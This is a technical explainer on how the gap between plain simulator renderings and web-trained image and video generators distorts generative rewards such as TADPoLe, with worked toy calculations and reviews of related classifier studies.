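# The rendering gap between simulator images and the training images of generative reward models

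## How a generative model scores a simulator frame

A generative reward is a training signal that a pretrained image or video generator supplies to a simulated agent. A person writes a short prompt, such as "a person kneeling", and a simulator draws frames of the agent as it moves. The generator's response to each frame and the prompt yields a score, which the agent learns to raise. These generators learned from photographs and videos on the internet. Simulator frames look very different, with plain surfaces, flat light, unusual camera positions and bodies made of simple shapes. This difference is the rendering gap. The agent has little else to learn from, so any error the gap introduces into the score also affects what the agent learns.

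Luo, He and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of this kind, TADPoLe, in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*. They used it to train a simulated humanoid and dog to hold poses and walk, and a simulated robot arm to handle objects.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, which for a simulated body means roughly the positions and speeds of its joints. A policy, the rule being trained, picks an action, the simulator computes the next state, and a reward function returns a number. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time. Writing the reward function by hand works well when the task has a quantity to measure. For example, ManiSkill, a robot simulation library, sets targets for a standard humanoid of 1.4 for standing height, 1 for walking speed and 10 for running speed (*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*).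 Kneeling and doing the splits have no such obvious measure. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) describes hand-written rewards as often infeasible, and the usual alternative, a reward model that learns from human feedback, as often very expensive. With a vision-language model as the reward model, a one-sentence prompt can specify the task.

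MuJoCo, the physics engine that simulates the humanoid and the dog, tracks bodies, joints and contacts without using images. A separate rendering step puts a virtual camera and lights into the scene and draws what the camera would record. Repainting the floor or moving the camera therefore doesn't change the physics.

### Noise prediction as a test of fit

A diffusion model is a generator that learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a captioned image $x_0$, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

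$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

Here $k$ is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (pure noise), and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $k$ rises. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and training reduces the squared distance between the noise it predicts and the noise actually added. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same objective for video models, with the text left out of some training examples. One network can therefore predict the noise in the same input both with the text (the conditional prediction) and without it (the unconditional prediction).

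How well a diffusion model removes noise from an image when given a text is a usable measure of whether the two match. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, used this to classify images. They added noise to an image, had the model denoise it with a prompt for each candidate label, and chose the label with the smallest error. Without further training, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen performed about as well as CLIP, a widely used model for matching images to text, across a wide range of datasets.

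A single measurement of the error is unreliable because the error varies with the noise added to the image. Clark and Jaini cut the number of samples roughly a hundredfold by testing every label on the same noisy images. They also discarded implausible labels early. The classifier still typically needed tens of samples per label.

### The TADPoLe reward

Luo and colleagues treat the agent as a kind of video generator, in which the policy chooses actions and the simulator turns them into frames. A frozen diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, then scores the frames. After action $a_t$, the simulator reaches state $s_{t+1}$ and renders the frame $o_{t+1}$. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed encoding of an image, so the program encodes the frame before mixing in a noise vector $\epsilon_0$ at an intermediate noise level, between 400 and 500 for poses. The model predicts the noise twice, once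 with the prompt ($\hat\epsilon_y$) and once without ($\hat\epsilon_\varnothing$), and two quantities follow from these predictions.

The alignment term is the squared distance between them:

$$r_t^{\text{align}} = \lVert \hat\epsilon_y - \hat\epsilon_\varnothing \rVert^2$$

Luo and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why a larger difference between the predictions made with and without text should be rewarded. Without text, the model moves the noisy frame towards the nearest clean image. If the frame still holds features that fit the prompt, the text moves the prediction further, towards the kind of image the prompt describes, and the two predictions separate. If nothing in the frame fits, the text has less to act on and the predictions stay closer together.

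The reconstruction term measures how much closer the prompt brings the prediction to the true noise:

$$r_t^{\text{rec}} = \lVert \hat\epsilon_\varnothing - \epsilon_0 \rVert^2 - \lVert \hat\epsilon_y - \epsilon_0 \rVert^2$$

A model that recovers the exact noise added to a frame has in effect restored the original frame. Luo and colleagues take this recovery as a sign that the frame looks natural by the standard of the training images.

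Let $d = \hat\epsilon_y - \hat\epsilon_\varnothing$ be the shift that the prompt causes in the prediction, and let $e = \epsilon_0 - \hat\epsilon_\varnothing$ be the error of the prediction made without the prompt. The alignment term is then $\lVert d \rVert^2$, and the reconstruction term is $2\,d \cdot e - \lVert d \rVert^2$. Both terms depend on the size of the shift, but only the reconstruction term also depends on its direction.

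The full reward weights each term, compresses it and adds the results:

$$r_t = \text{symlog}(w_1\, r_t^{\text{align}}) + \text{symlog}(w_2\, r_t^{\text{rec}}), \qquad \text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

with $w_1 = 2000$ and $w_2 = 200$. The symlog function comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, who wanted one learning method to cope with quantities whose scale varies from task to task. It keeps the sign of its input, leaves values near zero almost unchanged and squashes large ones, so that 0.05 becomes 0.049 and 100 becomes 4.6.

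Suppose, as a toy example, that an encoding has two numbers instead of the many thousands in a real one. The true noise is (1, 0), the unconditional prediction is (0.8, 0.3) and the conditional prediction is (0.9, 0.1).

- Alignment: $(0.9-0.8)^2 + (0.1-0.3)^2 = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$.
- Error without the prompt: $(0.8-1)^2 + (0.3-0)^2 = 0.13$.
- Error with the prompt: $(0.9-1)^2 + (0.1-0)^2 = 0.02$.
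- Reconstruction: $0.13 - 0.02 = 0.11$.
- Reward with both weights at 1: $\ln 1.05 + \ln 1.11 \approx 0.049 + 0.104 = 0.153$.

Reversing the shift makes the conditional prediction (0.7, 0.5). Alignment is still 0.05, but the error with the prompt rises to 0.34, reconstruction drops to −0.21, and the reward is about −0.142.

Something like this reversal can happen with real frames. Luo and colleagues took frames of a dog that had collapsed on the floor, added noise, and had Stable Diffusion fully denoise them with the prompt "a dog walking". The output showed dogs standing upright or walking, so the prompt had pulled the result away from the frame, which the alignment term alone cannot penalize.

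The weights of 2000 and 200 are large because the real terms are far smaller than the toy numbers. Luo and colleagues describe the distance as a mean squared error and chose the weights to keep the whole reward roughly between 0 and 1. For instance, an alignment term of 0.0003, multiplied by 2000, would contribute symlog(0.6), or 0.47.

They picked the two values after a light search on two humanoid tasks, judging the results by the simulator's own hand-written reward. Swapping the weights lowered the standing score only from 262 to 250, but lowered the walking score from 226 to 3. Removing symlog had a similar effect, with standing falling from 267 to 240 and walking from 226 to 5. The symlog comparison averages three training runs per setting. The main walking experiment, with five runs, averaged 146 with a standard deviation of 48, so the smaller differences in these comparisons are not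 very reliable, but chance is a less likely explanation for the drops to single digits.

Part of that spread probably comes from the reward. TADPoLe feeds the same noisy frame to both predictions, much as Clark and Jaini did across labels. But it draws only one noise vector per frame, so the same pose can receive a different score each time it occurs. Luo and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, since policies trained on the same prompt can behave differently.

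### Scoring short runs of video

A single frame cannot show speed, and often cannot show direction. For walking, Luo and colleagues therefore use a second version, Video-TADPoLe, which scores short runs of frames with a text-to-video model. For a window of $n$ consecutive frames, the program adds separate noise to each frame, and the video model predicts the noise for the whole window, with and without the prompt. This gives one alignment term and one reconstruction term per frame. Away from the ends of an episode, each frame belongs to $n$ overlapping windows and stands at a different position in each, and the reward averages over them:

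$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\text{symlog}(w_1 A_i) + \text{symlog}(w_2 R_i)\Big]$$

where $A_i$ and $R_i$ are the alignment and reconstruction terms of frame $o_{t+1}$ in the window where it stands at position $i$. With $n = 4$, one window runs from $o_{t+1}$ to $o_{t+4}$, another from $o_{t-2}$ to $o_{t+1}$, and two lie in between. An action's reward thus depends partly on frames that come later, and the program has to wait for them. With $n = 1$ the formula reduces to the single-frame one, though with a video model doing the predicting.

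Luo and colleagues tried windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames, and found that agents did consistently worse with the 8-frame window. The 2025 paper by Luo and colleagues adds a stride, which moves the window several steps at a time to save computation. Its experiments use a window of 8 and a stride of 4.

A contrastive reward uses a model such as CLIP to turn the frame into one vector and the prompt into another. In the basic form that Rocamonde and colleagues use, the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This calculation involves no noise, and it has no counterpart to the reconstruction term because the model generates nothing.

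### Pixels for the reward, joint states for the policy

In TADPoLe's published algorithm, the policy picks its action from the state $s_t$, and the rendered frame is used only to compute the reward. TADPoLe trains its policies with TD-MPC, a method from Hansen, Wang and Su's *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) that learns to predict how states change and what reward follows, then plans a few steps ahead. TD-MPC accepts either joint states or camera images, and Hansen and colleagues list separate settings for images, including a batch size of 256. Luo and colleagues' list for TADPoLe omits the image settings and keeps batch sizes of 512 for the humanoid and 2,048 for the dog. From the algorithm and these settings, it is fairly safe to infer that the policy acts on joint states.

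The separation makes the rendering gap easier to study. A policy that reads joint states never receives the scene's textures, so new scenery can change what the agent learns only through the reward. With a robot that steers by camera, a failure could also come from its own vision coping badly with an unfamiliar texture. Luo and colleagues changed the scenery around the humanoid and the dog to green grass and blue sky, and the code in brown-palm's *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning (TADPoLe)* includes the two picture files.

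In the robot-arm tasks, which come from the Meta-World benchmark, the reward also includes a signal from the simulator whenever the arm completes the task, so the frames drive only part of the learning.

### What the generators learned from

Single-frame TADPoLe uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model of about 1.3 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes the training data of version 2 as a subset of LAION-5B (an open collection of captioned web images) with explicit material filtered out. According to a Hugging Face card for version 2.1, the subset kept only images with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5, where the score is a program's estimate of how much people would like a picture. The model therefore learned a distribution of images that leans towards attractive web pictures, and a bare simulator frame is unlikely under that distribution.

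Video-TADPoLe uses AnimateDiff, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. AnimateDiff adds a motion module, trained on captioned clips from the WebVid-10M dataset, to the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two versions of TADPoLe therefore differ in their image model as well as in their access to motion, and a difference in their results could come from either or both.

A simulator frame differs from such images in its surfaces, lighting, camera position and bodies. Simulated surfaces are often a single colour or a repeating pattern, with no grain, dirt or wear. The light comes from a few idealised sources and does not bounce between objects, so shading is flat and shadows are hard. The camera sits wherever the environment's author put it, which may be at a height or distance that few photographers would choose. The humanoid's body is a set of capsules and spheres with no clothes, skin or face.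 Luo and colleagues remark that Meta-World's robot arm and rendering quality are quite unlike the images Stable Diffusion trained on, although TADPoLe still learned several of the tasks there. A change to the rendering can address one of these differences without affecting the others. For example, making the ground look like green grass does not make a body built from capsules look more realistic.

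## Where the mismatch enters the score

Imagine that a simulated humanoid kneels twice with identical joint positions, first in a bare scene and then in one with grass, sky and a convincing shadow. The behaviour is the same, but TADPoLe would probably pay two different rewards. The difference arises mainly in the conditional prediction. Stable Diffusion learned the phrase "a person kneeling" from captioned pictures of people with faces and clothes, in rooms and gardens. When the prompt shifts the prediction for a noisy simulator frame, it shifts it towards pictures of that kind. Part of the shift depends on the pose and part on the look of the frame:

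$$d = m + s$$

As before, $d$ is the shift that the prompt causes. The pose contributes $m$ and the unfamiliar look contributes $s$. Neither can be measured from a real frame, but the split makes the problem easier to follow. The alignment term is the squared length of $m + s$, so it mixes the frame's match to the text with the expectation that the frame should look like a photograph.

### A frame that the prompt redraws

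The toy example from the previous section, with true noise (1, 0) and an unconditional prediction of (0.8, 0.3), serves as the well-matched frame. In a second, hypothetical frame, the prompt shifts the prediction strongly towards a photograph, and the conditional prediction is (0.4, −0.3).

- Alignment: $(0.4-0.8)^2 + (-0.3-0.3)^2 = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$.
- Error with the prompt: $(0.4-1)^2 + (-0.3-0)^2 = 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45$.
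- Reconstruction: $0.13 - 0.45 = -0.32$.
- Reward with both weights at 1: $\ln 1.52 - \ln 1.32 \approx 0.419 - 0.278 = 0.141$.

The prompt has more than tripled the error, yet the score is close to the well-matched frame's 0.153. TADPoLe also gives alignment a weight of 10 and reconstruction a weight of 1. With these weights, the well-matched frame scores $\ln 1.5 + \ln 1.11 \approx 0.51$, and the redrawn frame scores much higher, at $\ln 6.2 - \ln 1.32 \approx 1.55$.

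The example keeps only the ratio of the published weights. Applying 2000 and 200 to the toy numbers would reverse the ranking, with about 7.75 for the well-matched frame and 2.77 for the redrawn one, because symlog flattens large values so strongly. Real terms are thousands of times smaller than the toy ones, and after weighting they mostly stay in the range where symlog changes little. There the reward is roughly

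$$r \approx w_2\left(9\lVert d \rVert^2 + 2\,d\cdot e\right)$$

where $e$ is the error of the unconditional prediction and $w_1 = 10\,w_2$. A shift at right angles to $e$ does nothing to recover the true noise, but it still earns $9\,w_2\lVert d\rVert^2$. Even a shift in exactly the wrong direction earns a positive reward once it is longer than two ninths of $e$. The reconstruction term therefore protects against short wrong shifts and fails against long ones.

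Weighting reconstruction more heavily is an obvious fix, but it made the policies worse in Luo and colleagues' small search over weights, which doesn't show why. Raising $w_2$ from 200 to 1000 lowered the standing score from 262 to 196 and the walking score from 226 to 152. At 2000, the standing score was 218 and the walking score was 90.

The toy example also seems to conflict with the paper's hypothesis that a better match produces a larger alignment term. At noise level 500, Stable Diffusion restored frames of a walking dog fairly accurately but redrew the collapsed one. If the same redrawing occurs in the single-step predictions that TADPoLe uses, the collapsed dog could have the larger alignment term. The paper's other results suggest that this does not usually determine the total reward. Matching pairs of frame and prompt received clearly higher rewards than non-matching pairs at intermediate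 noise levels. During training on "a person walking", the video version's reward also rose and fell with the simulator's hand-written walking reward. But those runs used scenery with grass and sky, so they provide little evidence about a bare scene.

### Constant and state-dependent mismatch

There is good reason to doubt that the rendering gap matters much, because reinforcement learning responds to differences in total reward, and adding the same amount to every frame doesn't change those differences. If the look of the simulator adds $c$ to the reward at each step, a 300-step episode gains $300c$ whether the agent kneels, stands or falls over. Discounting changes the size of this bonus but leaves it equal for all behaviours. The argument applies well to the humanoid and the dog, because Luo and colleagues fixed their episodes at 300 steps and these environments have no rule that ends an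 episode early.

A constant reward offset can change which behavior the agent learns when episodes can end early. Suppose the offset is 0.2 per step and a fall ends the episode at step 100. An agent that falls collects 20 from the offset, while one that stays upright for 300 steps collects 60, which is 40 more whatever the prompt asks for. A negative offset would instead encourage the agent to fall quickly.

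When episodes have a fixed length, the dangerous part of the mismatch is whatever changes with the agent's state. An upright humanoid made of capsules still has an outline that many photographs share, but the same body folded up on the floor may look like nothing in the training images. If the look of the frame raises the reward for upright poses, an agent with the prompt "a person kneeling" receives some of its reward for standing. The camera can also make the mismatch vary with the agent's state, because a body that moves away from a fixed camera fills less of the frame and exposes more floor, and a moving camera brings new background into view.

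A large constant part of the score can also do harm by leaving little difference between the scores of different behaviours. Luo and colleagues report that for certain prompts the agent could stay still, because the reward may respond more to the noun than to the details of the goal. For example, a reward for looking like a dog hardly changes when the dog starts to walk, because it already looked like a dog when it was standing still.

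Nor does a constant influence on the predictions guarantee a constant reward. Squaring the shift gives

$$\lVert m + s\rVert^2 = \lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert s\rVert^2 + 2\,m\cdot s$$

and the last part depends on the pose even if $s$ is identical in every frame. Let one pose have $m = (0.1, 0.2)$ and another $m = (-0.2, 0.2)$. Without any influence from the look, their alignment terms are 0.05 and 0.08, so the second pose wins. With $s = (0.3, 0)$ in both frames, the terms become 0.20 and 0.05, and the first pose wins. In a real encoding, with thousands of numbers, $m$ and $s$ could be nearly at right angles, which would make the cross term small. Luo and colleagues did not measure this.

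Because of the symlog function, adding the same offset to every alignment term does not shift every score equally. Suppose behaviour P has a weighted alignment of 1.0 and a reconstruction of 0, while behaviour Q has 0.5 and 0.15. After symlog, P scores 0.69 and Q scores 0.41 + 0.14 = 0.55. If we add 5 to both alignment terms, P scores $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ and Q scores $\ln 6.5 + \ln 1.15 \approx 2.01$. P's advantage in alignment shrinks from 0.29 to 0.07, so the 0.14 that Q gains from reconstruction is now enough to put it ahead.

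TADPoLe's settings should produce an offset below 5, since the weights keep the whole reward roughly between 0 and 1. If one term alone brings the reward to 1, its value before symlog is about 1.7, and symlog shrinks any small change there to a little over a third of its size. This moderate compression matters more because TADPoLe draws only one noise vector for each frame, so the agent has to detect the reduced differences despite the resulting random variation.

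### The empty prompt and the missing description

The unconditional prediction contributes to the mismatch as well as the conditional one. *Rethinking Score Distillation as a Bridge Between Image Distributions* (McAllister, Ge and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in score distillation sampling, a technique for making images and 3D objects with a frozen diffusion model. A program starts from a random image or a rough 3D shape, renders it, adds noise, and obtains predictions with and without the prompt. It then changes the image or shape along the difference between the two predictions. This difference is the same vector $d$ whose squared length is the alignment term in TADPoLe's reward. Luo and colleagues cite DreamFusion, which introduced score distillation for 3D objects, as their inspiration for TADPoLe.

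The complete update contains other terms, but practitioners commonly multiply $d$ by about 100, and McAllister and colleagues obtained very similar results after dropping the other terms. They interpret $d$ as a step from a source distribution of images like the current one to a target distribution of images that the prompt describes. This requires the unconditional prediction to represent images like the current one. An empty prompt does this badly because it stands for images of anything, while the current image may be a render of an untextured 3D model. McAllister and colleagues call this a source distribution mismatch and blame it for the oversaturated, overly smooth pictures that score distillation tends to produce.

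A test of the diagnosis used 5,000 captions from the COCO dataset and optimised one image per caption for 2,500 steps. Quality was measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Ordinary sampling from the same diffusion model gave 49.1, and standard score distillation gave 86.0. Replacing the empty prompt with a description of the current image's flaws lowered this to 67.9, and this remedy has a counterpart for simulator frames. Variational score distillation, an existing method that trains a small add-on network to represent the current images as they change, reached 59.2 but took 16 minutes per image instead of 4.5. Representing the current images more accurately thus removed about half of the excess FID over ordinary sampling with the first method and nearly three quarters with the second.

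Score distillation also introduces a sizable error because it uses one denoising step to estimate a direction that would properly take many. When McAllister and colleagues simulated the full path and kept the empty prompt, FID fell to 63.3, a bigger improvement than the verbal description had brought. TADPoLe also relies on single-step predictions, so some of the apparent rendering problem in its rewards may come from this shortcut.

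Part of $d$ points towards features of photographs, such as skin, clothes and natural light. A program that optimises an image can follow this part and make the image more realistic. But a policy can change only the body's pose, so this part remains in the reward however long the agent trains. The FID results therefore support the explanation of why $d$ contains this part, but they don't measure how much a better description would improve a policy.

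### Too little noise and too much

The noise level determines how much of the frame's appearance reaches the model. With little noise, the frame is still visible, and the model's predictions with and without text both recover it. Luo and colleagues point out that the reward can then fall as the match improves, because a frame that already fits the prompt needs no help from the text and its two predictions nearly coincide. With too much noise, hardly any of the layout survives, and the model fills in general structure regardless of the text. In their plots of reward against noise level, matching and non-matching image-text pairs receive similar rewards at both ends and clearly different rewards in the middle.

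Video-TADPoLe uses noise levels of 500 to 600, compared with 400 to 500 in the single-frame version. Each frame in a video window has its own noise, so a detail hidden in one frame may be visible in the next, and the video model can copy it from there. Luo and colleagues think that more noise forces the model to rely on the text and on what it has learned about motion. In support of this, AnimateDiff restored heavily corrupted videos better than Stable Diffusion did frame by frame.

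The useful range probably differs between models and images. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) illustrated this in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and a picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear. They added noise to the picture and had the model denoise it with a right and a wrong caption. At a noise level of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the caption made almost no difference. At 0.96, the model overwrote the picture. It made edits that reflected the caption and preserved the original structure only between 0.73 and 0.93. This range can't be compared directly with TADPoLe's, which is much lower, because Stable Diffusion 3 mixes image and noise by a different formula. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) gives each class of object its own window of noise levels for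 classification. If the best window depends on the object in the prompt, a fixed band of 400 to 500 will suit some prompts better than others. One possible remedy is to choose the band from sample videos.

Light noise leaves a simulator frame's hard edges and flat surfaces intact, so the model works on an image unlike those it trained on. Heavy noise hides these features, but the model then adds photographic content that wasn't in the frame.

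### From comparing prompts to comparing frames

Most of the detailed evidence on how diffusion models respond to unfamiliar images comes from their use as classifiers, a method that Clark and Jaini introduced. This evidence may not carry over fully to rewards, because a classifier compares prompts for a fixed image, while a reward compares frames for a fixed prompt. If an odd texture raises the error equally for "dog" and "cat", the classifier's choice stays the same. But if the texture raises the error more in some frames than in others, it can change their relative rewards. For the reconstruction term, subtracting the unconditional error reduces this problem, but only to the extent that the texture affects the conditional and unconditional predictions equally.

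A classifier uses only the noise-prediction error, which corresponds to the reconstruction term, and has no equivalent of the alignment term, which has most of the weight in TADPoLe. It usually averages over dozens of noise samples, while TADPoLe uses one. Nobody optimises the test images to fool a classifier, but a policy trains for two million steps to find behaviour that scores well. Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time can still leave an agent many mistakes to exploit. So a factor that harms classification is likely to harm the reward too, but good classification is only weak evidence that the reward is safe.

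### Shape, texture and background

The most encouraging result is that some image generators, when used as classifiers, favor shape over surface texture about as strongly as people do. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three generators on images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. They measured shape bias, which is the share of decisions that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. Google's Imagen scored 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%, against an average of 96% for people. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 21%. CLIP scored 80% with one prompt and 57% with its usual set of 80 prompts.

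Jaini and colleagues attribute much of this preference to the noise in diffusion training. Noise hides fine detail, where most texture lies, and leaves the broad layout. To check this, they trained a ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. When they also added noise to the test images, shape bias reached 78%, although accuracy across their 17 sets of distorted images fell from 56% to 43%. If a generative reward works similarly, the plain surfaces of a simulated body should matter less than its outline.

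The 99% and 93% figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the test images do not show both cues clearly. Human raters agreed well about the shapes but poorly about the textures. Shape bias is also a ratio, so it does not measure how often a model recognises either cue. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. The test also limits answers to a short list of classes, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

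Other work questions what the test measures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in these images contains colour and fragments of shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background raises the shape-bias score, even though the object's shape and the model are unchanged.

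Other tests also support the finding. The 17 sets included sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings, and across all of them Stable Diffusion reached 69% and Imagen 71%, which is close to human accuracy. Images without natural surfaces resemble simulator frames more closely than a dog made of clocks does. However, all three generators did considerably worse than people on rotated images. A simulated body rotates whenever it falls, so this weakness could produce the kind of mismatch that changes with the agent's state.

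Backgrounds are a greater concern. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder, on images of 20 kinds of object in which only the background changed. The diffusion classifier scored 91.4% with the original backgrounds, 76.8% with backgrounds of conflicting colours and 72.4% with conflicting textures. OpenCLIP fell much less, from 97.5% to 92.0% and 90.1%. Removing the background altogether also lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy, to 81.3%, while backgrounds generated to suit the object's name raised it to 97.0%.

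Fathi and colleagues trace the effect to the way the classifier adds up its error over the whole image. A large region contributes more than a small one, whether or not it is relevant to the prompt. In their error maps, the background accounted for more of the error than the object at every noise level. They found the same tendency with objects of different sizes. When the wrong caption misnamed the largest object, the classifier rejected it 95% of the time, but when the caption misnamed a smaller object next to a large one, accuracy fell to 59%. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 77%. Stable Diffusion 3 showed similar patterns.

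TADPoLe also sums its terms over the whole frame, most of which can be floor and sky. In a scene that never changes, the background's contribution should be fairly steady, so much of it will be a harmless constant. The background still adds random variation, because each new noise vector changes the predictions there. If the camera follows the agent, the background's contribution can also change with the agent's behaviour.

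Fathi and colleagues call this dependence intrinsic to scoring by reconstruction error, which may be too strong. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports state-of-the-art accuracy under distribution shift for diffusion models trained from scratch as classifiers. Its benchmarks include Waterbirds, where the correlation between bird type and background in the training images no longer holds at test time. But those models were trained on labelled images for the task, unlike a frozen generator given a text prompt.

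### Images from another generator

Changing the background alters both the content of a picture and its look. Jeong and colleagues built Self-Bench to isolate the look, by having diffusion models classify images made by diffusion models. The researchers took prompts from GenEval, a benchmark for image generators, and generated four images per prompt with each of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 Medium. Three annotators removed the failed images. Each model then had to pick the right caption for each remaining image, including those made by the other two models. The tasks stay the same while the style of the images changes. The table gives accuracy on two of the six tasks.

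| Task | Classifier | Images by 1.5 | Images by 2.0 | Images by 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Two objects | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 85% | 98% | 92% |
| Two objects | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 57% | 63% | 98% |
| Counting | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 76% | 59% | 60% |
| Counting | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 49% | 95% | 61% |
| Counting | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 53% | 57% | 91% |

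The models count much better in their own images than in images from a closely related model. On two-object images, the oldest model's score barely drops, while the newest model's falls by 35 to 41 points. Image difficulty cannot explain this, because the largest OpenCLIP models scored 94% or more on all three sets of two-object images. The sets differ in content because each generator failed on different prompts, and some are small (the counting set from version 1.5 has 98 images). But the drops for version 3 are too large and consistent to dismiss.

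Version 3 generates the best images of the three but is the most sensitive to an unfamiliar style. Jeong and colleagues suspect the cause is its smaller, more heavily filtered training set. TADPoLe's image models, versions 2.1 and 1.5, are closer to the two less sensitive versions. Replacing them with a newer generator that makes better images could therefore make the reward worse on plain simulator frames.

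Reweighting the noise levels can recover part of the loss. A standard diffusion classifier weights every noise level equally, but on images generated by version 2.0, version 3 had near-zero accuracy at more than half of the levels when each was used alone. Jeong and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of weights over the noise levels, using 5% of a dataset for fitting and another 5% for validation. This raised version 3's accuracy from 63% to 98% on a CLEVR task that asks which colour belongs to which object, and from 30% to 42% on WhatsUp A, a test of spatial relations between objects. CLEVR consists of computer-rendered scenes of plain cubes, spheres and cylinders, so its images are the closest in this work to simulator frames.

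For version 3, the gains tended to be larger on datasets that looked less like its own images, as measured with CLIP. The comparison covers only seven datasets, and the two older models showed no such pattern. They also gained less overall, improving by 8 or 9 points on the CLEVR colour task. A noise band chosen for one model may be far from the best for another, and a simple rule does not replace fitting the weights. When Jeong and colleagues restricted version 3 to the upper half of the noise range, its accuracy on the CLEVR task fell from 63% to 59%. Fitting the weights takes labelled examples. For a reward, these would be frames of the simulated agent, each labelled with how well it fits the prompt.

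## Textures, lighting and camera position

Repainting a simulated scene, by contrast, requires no labelled frames. The clearest test of whether repainting helps used CLIP as the reward model instead of a generator. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a standard MuJoCo humanoid on the prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling" in three versions of one scene. The first kept the simulator's original colours and camera. In the second, they recoloured the body and background to look more realistic. In the third, they also replaced the original camera, which moves with the agent, with a fixed one angled slightly down at it.

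| Successful episodes | Original camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 36% | not tested |
| More realistic colours | 91% | 100% |

An episode lasted 100 steps and counted as a success if the humanoid spent at least half of them kneeling on both knees without losing its balance.

The new colours alone added 55 percentage points. For their main results, the researchers evaluated only the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. If they did the same here, each percentage describes a single policy and is weak evidence of how often training would succeed. One author rated the episodes, and the paper warns that this procedure is basic and might be biased. Lenient rating is unlikely to explain the 55-point gain, but it could explain much of the 9-point difference between 91% and 100%.

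The paper calls the texture change critical and the camera's contribution modest. That comparison doesn't measure the camera's effect fairly, because the researchers moved the camera only after the new colours had left 9 points to gain. With the original colours, moving the camera might have added anything from 0 to 64 points. The comparison also covered only kneeling. The camera may matter more for other poses, since its original position can make some tasks impossible to judge, which is why the researchers moved it.

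The recolouring changed the body and the background together, so it is hard to say how much of the 55 points would carry over to a generator. Stable Diffusion relied more on shape than CLIP did in the tests by Jaini and colleagues, so the colour of the body should affect it less. But backgrounds misled it more easily than CLIP in the tests by Fathi and colleagues, so the colour of the scenery could affect it more.

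Realistic colours were not enough by themselves either. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest CLIP model available at the time. The success rate was 0% with each of three smaller models, including the next largest.

### A car on a hill and a pole on a cart

Rocamonde and colleagues had already seen an effect of textures in a simpler task, Mountain Car, where an underpowered car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag at the top. With the standard rendering, a bare line drawing, the CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place but was too irregular to guide the car there, and training failed. The researchers then gave the mountain and car realistic textures and added a second prompt describing the neutral scene. Together, these changes produced a reward that rose smoothly towards the flag, and the trained agents reached 100% success in most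 settings.

"Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning" concludes that CLIP rewards are meaningful only in environments photorealistic enough for CLIP to interpret. The paper's CartPole results suggest that this is too strong. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the standard rendering is about as abstract as Mountain Car's. The CLIP reward was still highest with the pole upright, and agents reached 100% success without new textures.

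The prompts are a likely reason for the difference. The prompt for the pole task describes a "pole vertically upright on top of the cart", which two simple shapes can show. The prompt for the car task describes a car "at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag", and a curved line hardly looks like a mountain. The textures may have helped by making the objects in the prompt recognisable, with photographic realism as a side effect. If so, making those objects recognisable first would be more useful than adding detailed grain to a floor that the prompt doesn't mention.

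The researchers also removed the rules that normally end these episodes early. Otherwise, any positive reward would have taught the agent to keep the pole up. In place of the rules, they describe a penalty for dropping the pole and a positive reward for reaching the flag. The CLIP score may therefore not have been the agents' only source of information. This doesn't undermine the comparison between textured and untextured hills, as long as both versions had the same extra reward.

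### TADPoLe's grass and sky

In the TADPoLe paper, Luo and colleagues compared reward weights, normalisation methods and window lengths, but they reported no run without the added grass and sky, so readers can't tell whether the grass was essential, slightly helpful or irrelevant.

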